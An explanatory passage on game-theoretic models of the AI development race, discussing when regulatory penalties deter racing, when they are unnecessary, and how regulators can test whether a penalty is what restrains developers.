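Developers may keep racing under a large enough penalty because they doubt that their rivals will hold back. With a penalty of 0.6 in the worked example, both players would rather hold back together, but each needs to be 78% sure that the other will. If they race and pay the penalty, a regulator could raise it to 0.8, which lowers the required confidence, p*, to 33%, or keep it at 0.6 and show each player that the other has stopped. A penalty is too weak if developers keep racing after seeing reliable proof of their rivals' restraint. Other warning signs are that developers set money aside for fines or move their training to countries that don't impose them.

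Penalties can also be unnecessary. In the earlier example from Han and colleagues, regulation helps only when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. When the risk is higher, regulation has no effect because developers choose safety anyway. When it is lower, regulation makes developers worse off because they would all do better by taking the risk. But the model includes only the developers' own gains and losses, so we can't conclude from it that a fine is a mistake when other people bear part of the danger.

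If a regulator never has to fine anyone, its penalty may be working, nobody may have wanted to race, or it may be failing to catch those who do. It can learn more from developers that the rule doesn't cover. If they hold back just as much, and no other rule would have caught them racing, the penalty probably isn't what restrains the developers it covers. If developers stay far below a limit instead of just under it, that also suggests the limit isn't restraining them. The best test is a lapse in enforcement that developers expect to last. If they speed up, they needed the penalty, but if they hold back because they can see one another doing so, they are in an assurance game even without it.
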